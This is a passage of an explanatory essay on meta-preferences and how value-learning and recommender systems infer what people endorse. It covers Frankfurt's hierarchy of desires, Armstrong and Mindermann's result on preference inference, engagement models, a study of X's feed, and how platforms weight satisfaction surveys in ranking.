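# Meta-preferences in technical proposals for learning human values

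## What is a meta-preference, and how does it differ from a stated or revealed preference?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to want something or wishing that one did not. Philosophers call it a second-order or higher-order preference. In the 1970s, philosophers and economists used the idea to describe addicts and people who morally disapprove of their own tastes. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up later because many computer systems learn what people want from records of what they do, and people often do things they wish they did not want to do.

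Suppose Ruth watches celebrity gossip every night. When her video app offers a gossip clip beside a history documentary, she picks the gossip nine times in ten. When the app shows her a short survey, she ticks the box for less celebrity content. Although no survey has asked, she also wishes she did not enjoy gossip at all, because she thinks it makes her unkind.

Ruth's viewing shows a *revealed preference*, a preference inferred from what a person chooses or does. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), counts X as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Strictly applied, this rule makes Ruth indifferent between gossip and history, since she has picked each over the other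 at least once. People who work with real data therefore use statistical versions.

Her survey answer is a *stated preference*, one that a person reports when asked. The encyclopedia says such an answer can be read either as one more piece of behaviour, a tick in a box, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Anyone who runs a survey to learn what behaviour doesn't show needs the answer to be a report. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may not answer honestly and that a question's phrasing can influence their answers.

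Ruth's wish not to enjoy gossip is the *meta-preference*, because it is about what she enjoys, whereas "Less gossip tonight" is only about videos. Franklin and colleagues give the more serious example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't.

Stated preferences, revealed preferences and meta-preferences can all differ from one another. With the same viewing habits, Ruth might have ticked "less" only because that evening's clip was dull, and by Thursday she would tick something else. Her stated preference would then be a whim, with no meta-preference behind it. She might also have ticked "less" because it seemed the respectable answer, though she is content with her evenings. Or she might wish she were different but never have put it into words, and skip the survey. The app's log of her viewing is the same in every case, and in the first two her survey answer is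 the same as if she had ticked "less" because she wanted to change.

We would like to know what Ruth *endorses*, meaning what she approves of, on consideration, among her own preferences or the outcomes she might get. A survey answer is at best evidence of that, and it may be weaker evidence than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some authors who hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is framed. A meta-preference also differs from endorsement, because Ruth might think the matter over, decide that her dislike of her own taste is mostly snobbery picked up from a sister, and let the dislike go.

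### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

The standard account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the paper defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's *will* as the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want not only to have a particular first-order desire but also for it to be their will.

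Frankfurt separates second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to act on that desire, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A machine built to serve people's higher-order wishes would be making a mistake if it supplied the drug because the doctor wanted to crave it.

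Frankfurt's better-known example is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug and wants not to want it. Frankfurt contrasts this person with a "wanton" addict, who has never thought about which desire to act on and does not care, and with a willing addict, who is delighted to be one. All three take the drug, but they differ in their attitude to the desire they act on. Frankfurt thought that having attitudes of this kind, rather than being rational, made a creature a person. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described the underlying capacity as people's ability to detach themselves from what is going on in their minds, observe it, and approve or disapprove of what they notice themselves feeling.

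The philosopher Richard Jeffrey turned the idea into a logic in "Preferences Among Preferences" (1974). According to Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, Jeffrey's innovation was partly to treat the things preferred as sentences and to join them with a connective, "Pref". The result is also a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref", which lets the logic express preferences of higher and higher order.

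A smoker makes a good illustration. The psychologist Keith Stanovich discusses one, called John, in a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to work out what humanity would want after further moral development.) Write S for "John smokes" and N for "John does not smoke". In Jeffrey's manner:

- First order: S Pref N. John prefers to smoke.
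- Second order: (N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N). He would prefer to prefer not smoking.
- Third order: [(N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N)] Pref (S Pref N). He prefers having that second-order preference to having his preference for smoking.

Stanovich says that at the third order John has *ratified* his wish to be a non-smoker, which adds to the pressure to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. John might instead care more about smoking than about that wish, which might then weaken over time. Stanovich suspects that three levels is about the limit for most people, and he rejects what he sees as philosophers' habit of treating the highest level as the true self.

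A commenter on the same post points out that every method of asking people has difficulty distinguishing a real second-order preference from a belief that it is good to be the sort of person who has one. John might say "I wish I didn't want to smoke" because he wants to stop wanting cigarettes, or only because he thinks it proper to disapprove of smoking.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen criticises economists for giving a person one preference ordering and expecting it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually choose. Someone for whom one ordering did all this would be "a bit of a fool". Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, this was a way to formalise *commitment*,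 and Sen thought that moral judgements needed it.

Ruth could rank her options for the evening in the order she acts on: gossip, then the documentary, then telephoning her mother. She could also rank them by what would do her most good, which might put the documentary first, or by what she thinks she ought to do, which puts the telephone call first. Sen's higher ranking orders these lists. Jeffrey's connective compares single preferences, whereas Sen's ranking compares whole lists, which leaves room for degrees. Ruth may rate the list that is good for her above the one she lives by, and the dutiful one above both. This does not settle what she should do tonight, because it shows which list she thinks better but not how much weight that list ought to have against the one she acts on.

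### How machines learn what people want

*Value learning* is the attempt to build a system that infers from data what people want, so that the system can act accordingly. The result is usually a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If watching gossip gets 5 and watching a documentary gets 3, a system that maximises the function will put on the gossip.

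One way to find the numbers is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward the agent seems to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse method needs an assumption about how reward leads to action. Franklin and colleagues note the two common ones, which are that the person is rational, or that the person is "noisily" rational, choosing better options more often without always choosing the best. In its usual form, the noisy assumption makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. Ruth picks gossip nine times for every time she picks history, so her reward for gossip is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

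The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion may still be wrong about Ruth. The calculation represents her reasons as reward and everything else as noise, with no separate term for her wish to be different. If that wish shows up at all, it is in the one evening in ten when she watches the documentary, which the model treats as an error.

Recommender systems, the software that picks and orders posts, songs or videos for each user, do something similar on a very large scale. They commonly use *collaborative filtering*, which assumes that a user's preferences resemble those of other users with similar behaviour or background. For each item the system predicts what the user will do, and it combines the predictions into a *ranking score*, usually a weighted sum:

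score = w₁ × (chance of a click) + w₂ × (chance of a like) + w₃ × (expected minutes watched)

The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed. Clicks, likes, replies and watch time make up *engagement*, the industry's term for measurable activity on the platform. The company chooses the weights, and Franklin and colleagues observe that commercial recommenders serve the platform's interest in getting users to click, buy or stay.

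Franklin and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry had widely dropped systems that used people's ratings of content, because these systems were less effective at predicting behaviour. This is an odd way to judge ratings, since a user's past clicks will tend to predict their future clicks better than their opinion of the content does. The interesting part is the difference between their clicks and their opinions, which this test counts as error.

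### Sotala's objection

Kaj Sotala made the general form of this complaint early on, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). The paper starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which builds utility functions out of preference orderings. In that tradition, a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a choice. This has worked well for economists because they can model what people do without knowing why. But it makes each preference a black box with no internal structure, and Sotala argues that such a model has difficulty with internal conflicts and higher-order preferences. The main example is Frankfurt's addict, who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it.

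The other example is a psychological test for young children called "Less Is More". A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows they will get the treats on the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, and get two. Judged only by this choice, the child prefers fewer treats. Sotala says it seems safe to presume that the children were not happy about this, though the experimenters did not report their reactions. The test is a good argument against inferring preferences directly from behaviour. It is less clearly an example of a meta-preference, because the child doesn't object to wanting treats and just can't help pointing at the larger number.

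A utility function can represent the conflict between Ruth's taste for gossip and her wish to lose it, provided that the outcomes it ranks include facts about Ruth. It could give a higher number to a world in which she has lost that taste than to the present one. But a machine would have difficulty learning that number from her clicks, because they only record choices between clips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferences over things one cannot choose between, such as winning a particular lottery prize, as an argument against reducing preference to choice. Many meta-preferences are of this kind, though people can act on some of them, for example by joining a programme to stop smoking. A system has to understand the purpose of such an act before it can count it as evidence of a meta-preference.

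Sotala suggested that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward and that carry a positive or negative feeling. The suggestion rests partly on research that separates "wanting", which is closer to craving, from "liking", which is closer to enjoyment. Sotala focused on liking because things people want without liking may be closer to compulsions, and called this a preliminary conjecture. This focus would help the addict who no longer gets any pleasure from the drug, but it does much less for Ruth, who likes gossip very much and objects to liking it.

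To take account of her wish, a system therefore needs another source of information or another way of reasoning about the information it has. There are three kinds of proposals for this. Some use surveys about what people have just watched, or settings where people can say what they want. Others use conversations, in the hope that these will bring out a considered judgement where a tick-box would not. The third kind tries to construct a person's values formally. For example, Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has a research agenda for combining preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function.

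## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person endorses?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no algorithm can find even a person's ordinary preferences from behaviour alone, however long the record. A better algorithm and a longer log of clicks would therefore not be enough to work out that Ruth wishes she didn't enjoy gossip. This matters because the alternatives to reading a log, such as surveys, conversations and formal constructions, all take more work. They presented the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

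### Three explanations of one cake

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by two things. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants. A *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. What the person would do in every possible situation is their *policy*. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if feeding the reward function to the planner produces it:

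planner(reward function) = policy

An observer sees only a person's policy, meaning how they act in each situation, and has to infer both their preferences and how they turn those preferences into actions. This is like having to find two numbers knowing only that they add up to 12.

Take Tom, who eats cake whenever someone offers it to him. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that fit any policy at all, and for Tom they look like this:

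| What Tom wants | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How his planner chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Eats |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Eats |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Ignores reward and always eats | Eats |

The record of Tom's eating fits the explanation that he hates cake and eats it by mistake every time. We reject that explanation because of a belief about how people work, which the record doesn't contain. The record also fits a much more ordinary explanation, in which Tom likes cake, wishes he ate less of it, and gives in when there is a plate in front of him. In fact, it fits any reward function, if we pair that function with a suitable planner. Tom's reward function could value only stamps, as long as his planner ignored the stamps and chose to eat cake.

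More observation would not tell us which explanation of Tom's behaviour is right. Suppose we charge him £20 a slice, and he refuses. If he loves cake, then he wants the £20 more. If he is perfectly irrational, he does the opposite of what he wants, so he must want cake at £20. If he is a creature of habit, his habit includes refusing expensive cake. Each explanation fits the refusal after a small adjustment. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows Tom's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Every compatible pair predicts exactly that policy, so no observation could favour one over another. Watching a person in enough different environments would clear up the ambiguity that matters if we knew they were perfectly rational, but not if their rationality is unknown.

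Speech is also behaviour. If Tom says "I wish I ate less cake", the perfectly irrational Tom is saying the opposite of what would serve him, and the habitual Tom is giving an automatic response to the question. The theorem therefore applies to surveys too, and they help only if we assume that people tend to mean what they say.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any compatible pair produces Tom's policy when you run it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The programs for the three pairs in the table are barely longer than that, because they only add a line or two to the program for Tom's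 behaviour, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does, and then choose the highest reward".

A sensible account of Tom has to contain more, because it must state which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The account has to give the size of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and one person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

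Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step only as a conjecture. The sensible account might still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour, if behaviour really does come from wants and imperfect planning. Even then, program length would barely distinguish an account in which Tom loves cake from one in which he hates it. Reversing every number in the sensible reward function, and reversing the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, leaves the behaviour the same and changes the program's length by a few symbols at most.

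A wrong guess could also do great harm. *Regret* is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on Tom's behalf, some reward function consistent with his behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum.

### What a normative assumption adds

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One is that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want, which rules out the interpretation that Tom hates cake. Another is that what people say calmly about their habits counts for more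 than what they do when food is in front of them, but this is much more open to dispute. Armstrong later chose to look for preferences in the comparisons that people make in their heads.

Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision may help show what they want when their behaviour can't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. This is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for both. If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we could see whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's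 behaviour, and whether it calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We would still need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. An ordinary observer could learn a good deal by watching her on other evenings, but only by relying on many assumptions that people ordinarily make about each other.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a less formal version of the argument. A commenter there objected that a machine would need only a few obvious assumptions to infer a person's values from behaviour. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and chosen to make a sandwich with it, and this single case seems enough to rule out any reward function on which the commenter would rather be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular silly answer is easy to reject. But he thought that a huge number of answers nearly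 as silly would remain, and that anyone who ruled them all out would in effect have written the right answer by hand.

The commenter expected each test to remove many bad answers at once, but neither side could show how many would be left. I think the harder problem with any such list is that an obvious assumption can be false. Another participant considered the assumption that people's actions serve their wants better than random actions would. If people are making the future worse than random behaviour would, for reasons nobody yet understands, a machine with this assumption will infer that they want a worse future.

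### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) bases its model of social media on an explicit normative assumption. It begins with the example of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could just refill it.

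The user in the model has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual preferences, which is the normative assumption. They also suppose that the company only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users and none of it from greed. Four numbers describe a session:

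- *v*, the value of the content: the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- *W*, the benefit that system 2 would get from spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then goes on to the next item before system 2 can decide anything.

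Ruth opens her video app and watches until system 2 has had enough. On average this takes 1/(1 − q) clips, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. From then on the clips do nothing for system 2, and each one costs it W. But Ruth can leave only when a clip fails to appeal to system 1, and on average she watches another p/(1 − p) clips before that happens. So, if she opens the app at all:

clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

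benefit to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 4, W is 1 and q is 0.8. System 2 then wants to watch five clips on average and gains 3 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes the clips more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
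| 0.9375 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement quadruples while the benefit falls from 15 to zero. In the last row, Ruth would watch 24 clips and end up 4 worse off. Her system 2 can foresee this, so she never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. As the company increased moreishness, it would see engagement rise steadily until one of its heaviest users suddenly quit.

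Longer sessions can also mean that Ruth benefits more. With p at 0 and q at 0.95, she again watches 20 clips on average, but now the benefit is 60. More detailed records of session length may not reveal which case the company is in, because p and q affect session length in the same way. If q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, Ruth watches six clips on average and gains 14. If we swap the two numbers, she still watches six, with the same mix of long and short sessions, but gains only 2. As with Tom's cake, behaviour alone does not distinguish the two cases, even though nobody in this model is perfectly irrational.

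Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement does nearly as well for users as maximising their benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If the content varies widely in value, engagement can mislead even when system 1 plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have told them what they wanted to know.

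A company can learn more by asking users what they want. If Ruth says that she wants to watch five clips a night and the log shows that she watches nine, the four extra clips imply a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the time users spend watching more than they want, because that time is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

However, system 2 preferences don't quite match what a person endorses. Ruth's system 2 preferences favour stopping after five clips, but they still include enjoying those five as gossip, and the model can't represent her wish not to enjoy gossip at all. On reflection, some people would also be glad to follow their system 1 preferences for the evening.

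### What X showed 715 of its users

The model is purely theoretical, but *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real feeds. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects and ranks.

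Participants also completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, among them tradition, caring and humility. Epstein and colleagues identified the values in the posts with a language model trained on human judgements. People disagree about which values a post expresses, so the model adjusts its labels to the individual reader. The method comes from *Whose Values?* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which drew on 32,370 judgements by 1,079 people about 5,211 posts. The method's predictions matched people's judgements more closely than those judgements matched each other.

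Epstein and colleagues then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would get a boost in For You. The algorithm favoured posts expressing conservation values, such as tradition, security and conformity to rules, and held back posts about caring and concern for others. They also compared the order of each participant's own values with the order of the values in the feed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation.

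For posts from followed accounts the average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the values that the algorithm boosted, it was −0.15. The figures by party show where the mismatch was largest, and how it compares with participants' own reactions to posts:

| Correlation with a person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the For You algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
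| What the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts match people's values fairly well, but replies don't. Although replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, in the code that Twitter published in 2023 a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If each reply scored 27 points and every other reaction scored 1, replies would contribute about twice as many points as all the other reactions together. (The real formula uses predictions and more than two weights.) Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a user argues with a post they dislike, the algorithm shows them more posts like it, and they argue with those too.

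The evidence for the mismatch is better than the evidence for the loop. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the finding held up only for Democrats. The figures on participants' own reactions come from 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 replies, very few for a claim about two parties and 19 values. Epstein and colleagues say the loop still needs a causal test. Other people's reactions could also explain part of the gap, since posts popular across the whole site were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

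According to Stanford University's news article *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, because users liked and reposted such content less, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies.

The Schwartz questionnaire measures what matters to people in life, which may differ from what they want in a feed. Someone who values kindness most may still want to read about football. Even so, replies to posts show a problem that the potato chip example leaves out. A woman who cares about the climate may argue with a stranger who calls it a hoax, and on reflection she may be proud that she did. She endorses her reply but doesn't want more posts like the one that provoked it. Her self-control hasn't failed, but the algorithm has wrongly counted her objection as a request for more such posts.

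### Is behaviour more honest than talk?

A defender of behavioural data could answer that people give up nothing by stating a preference. They would say that people give surveys the answers that sound respectable, whereas someone who watches something for an hour has given up that time to do it.

Behaviour is sometimes better evidence of what a person endorses than what they say. If Ruth is content with how she spends her evenings but ticks "less celebrity content" because it seems the proper answer, her viewing is the better guide. The same goes for a man who says he loves jazz but never listens to it. Behaviour is most reliable when the choice is private, the person knows what they are choosing, nothing is tempting or provoking them, and they would make the same choice again the next morning.

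Behaviour on a social media feed often fails to show what people endorse. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2023 audit of Twitter, found that users were less likely to prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking picked for them, though that ranking kept them on the site for longer. Different behaviours can also suggest different preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that judges recommendations by clicks would therefore keep the first kind, while one that judges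 them by subscriptions might drop it.

The X study also gives a reason to take people's stated values seriously, since they predict moderately well which accounts people follow and which posts they like. If people stated these values only to look good, the values should have little to do with either. Some of the match may still come from wanting to look good, because other users can see whom a person follows and what they repost.

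## How do platforms turn satisfaction surveys into ranking signals?

Several large platforms ask a small sample of users what they thought of a particular video or post. The platforms train a model on the answers to predict how other users would have answered, and use its predictions to help order the feed. An app might ask a user about one clip in 200 and predict her opinion of the other 199.

Companies publish little about how they turn satisfaction surveys into ranking signals. For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what they could from public documents and a daylong workshop. The workshop's 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts or videos.

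### Surveys about one video and surveys about the whole app

Cunningham and colleagues call a question about a specific post or video, such as "Was this video worth your time?", an *item-level survey*. A *user-level survey* covers a person's overall experience or attitude, such as how satisfied they are with the app or whether anyone has bullied them on it in the past week.

Ranking systems mostly learn from item-level surveys, because they have to score each item separately. If a user says she is unhappy with the app as a whole, her answer doesn't show which clips to rank lower. Companies use these user-level surveys to judge whether a change to the feed has helped, but few changes have an effect large enough to detect. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In one test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction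 rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

Surveys about individual items may not show how a user feels about the whole session. Ruth could say that each of twenty clips was worth her time and still think she had wasted the evening. One platform at the workshop recommended surveys about a whole session as a compromise.

### Which views to sample and what to ask

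Platforms usually choose at random which views to ask users about. A small share of users does most of the liking and commenting, so a model trained only on likes and comments learns mainly about those users. A random survey also reaches people who never like or comment, if they are willing to answer.

Companies differ in which views they ask about. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025, *Retentive Relevance*) surveyed people about any video in their feed, including ones they had skipped. Li, Yu and colleagues at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou (2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*) waited until the user had watched seven seconds or half the video. Kuaishou's rule ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it excludes the videos they swiped away at once, which may be the ones they disliked most.

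A survey's wording makes a large difference. People at the workshop had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" got different answers. They had also found that respondents rarely gave less than a four on a five-point scale. This explains why YouTube once offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave satisfied viewers four answers to choose from.

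Some platforms tested different wordings until they found a question whose answers matched the quality measures they already had. A company that picks its question this way has partly decided which answers it wants before it surveys users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can also find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to demote some content. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The results may still well be good. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

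### Correcting for who answers

People are more likely to answer a survey when they are satisfied. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found this in a large set of survey responses at Google. A simple average of the answers will therefore overstate how satisfied users are.

Suppose two groups of users watch the same amount, and a platform shows each group 1,000 surveys. The eager group answers 10% of its surveys, and 80% of those answers are "satisfied". The reluctant group answers 2%, and 40% of those answers are "satisfied".

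| | Eager users | Reluctant users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | |
| "Satisfied" answers after weighting | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The raw average is 88 out of 120, or 73%. The platform corrects it with *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each answer by 1 divided by that person's chance of answering. An eager user's answer then stands for ten people and a reluctant user's for fifty. The corrected average is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

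Real platforms don't know how likely each user is to answer a survey, so they have to predict that too. Traverse and colleagues trained one neural network to predict both whether a user would respond and how satisfied they would be. At TikTok, *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a separate model to predict who would submit a survey. One of that model's most important inputs was how many surveys the person had submitted before.

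The correction helped most with people who seldom answer surveys. Yu and colleagues measured how often their model gave a higher score to a video that its viewer disliked than to one that its viewer didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. The figure rose from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to respond, and from 0.74 to 0.77 among all users.

Weighting can't correct for differences within a group. Suppose that satisfied people in the reluctant group are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. Then only 25% of the group is satisfied, although 40% of its respondents are, and the true average across both groups is 52.5%. Large weights also make the result less stable. In the table, one reluctant user who changes their mind moves the corrected average by 2.5 percentage points, whereas an eager user moves it by half a point. Yu and colleagues also mention that some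 people tap an answer at random.

### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of these, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. For the rest it needs a *survey-prediction model*, which learns from the few answers and predicts how any user would answer about any video. Typical inputs are the user's past behaviour, the video's topic and popularity, and the platform's existing predictions of clicks and likes.

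These predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model's performance varied by user or by kind of content, such as cats or politics.

It is also hard to check how well a model predicts any particular person's preferences. TikTok rarely gets survey answers from the same user about several videos, so Yu and colleagues tested their model's rankings for individuals against the videos those people had reported or disliked. Reports and dislikes are still behaviour, though they are more deliberate than watching.

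I think this is the most serious limitation for someone like Ruth. She may have answered only two surveys, so the model predicts her opinion of a clip largely from the answers of people who behave like her. If most heavy watchers of gossip are happy with it, the model will predict that she is too. The platform learns about gossip watchers as a group from the survey, but it can't distinguish Ruth from a contented viewer with the same history unless her own answers or other data reveal the difference.

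### Adding the prediction to the ranking score

Yu and colleagues give the formula that TikTok used to combine survey predictions with its other scores:

final score = w₁ × (chance of survey answer 1) + w₂ × (chance of survey answer 2) + … + other scores

The other scores include predictions that the user will like the video or follow its maker. A weight can be negative, so a high predicted chance of an "I don't like it" response lowers a video's ranking.

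A simpler example shows how the ranking depends on the weights. Video X has a predicted watching score of 0.8 and a predicted satisfaction score of 0.3, while video Y has 0.6 and 0.7. If watching has a weight of 1 and satisfaction has a weight of w, X scores 0.8 + 0.3w and Y scores 0.6 + 0.7w, so Y ranks higher when w is above 0.5.

| Weight on satisfaction | Score of X | Score of Y | Shown first |
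|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | X |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | Y |

Y ranks above X once the weight on satisfaction is more than half the weight on watching. Below that, the company can truthfully say it takes satisfaction into account, even though Ruth will still get X first.

A weak model makes this harder because its predictions tend to stay close to the average. If it predicted that X would satisfy 48% of viewers like Ruth and Y would satisfy 52%, the weight on satisfaction would have to be more than five times the weight on watching for Y to rank first.

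Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for choosing the weights. A full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, and a company would need many large, long experiments to find which combination keeps the most users over the years.

### Testing on live users

Before launching a new formula, a company usually tests it on a random group of users for a week or two and compares them with users who still have the old one. TikTok's survey model did well in this kind of comparison. Yu and colleagues report that after its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

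A short test can give misleading results about *retention*, or how many users keep coming back. Facebook once turned off some of its penalties on clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the predictions of at least one of their item-level survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys had shown no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and the company's definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way. Yu and colleagues have since published one long-term result from TikTok, where improving the survey model's design raised retention by 0.01%.

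If a company keeps only the survey questions that help retention, it will tend to drop those whose answers would lead it to show people less. Suppose an app asked Ruth whether she would be glad to have spent less time on it. A ranking system that acted on her honest answer might help her, but it could easily fail the company's retention test.

### YouTube's surveys

YouTube has described its surveys in public for longer than most platforms. In 2012 it began using watch time in its recommendations because people were clicking on videos that didn't contain what the title promised. Some engineers then worried that people were watching videos for hours and later thinking them a waste of time. One of them, Jim McFadden, had watched a graduation speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and noticed that nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked it.

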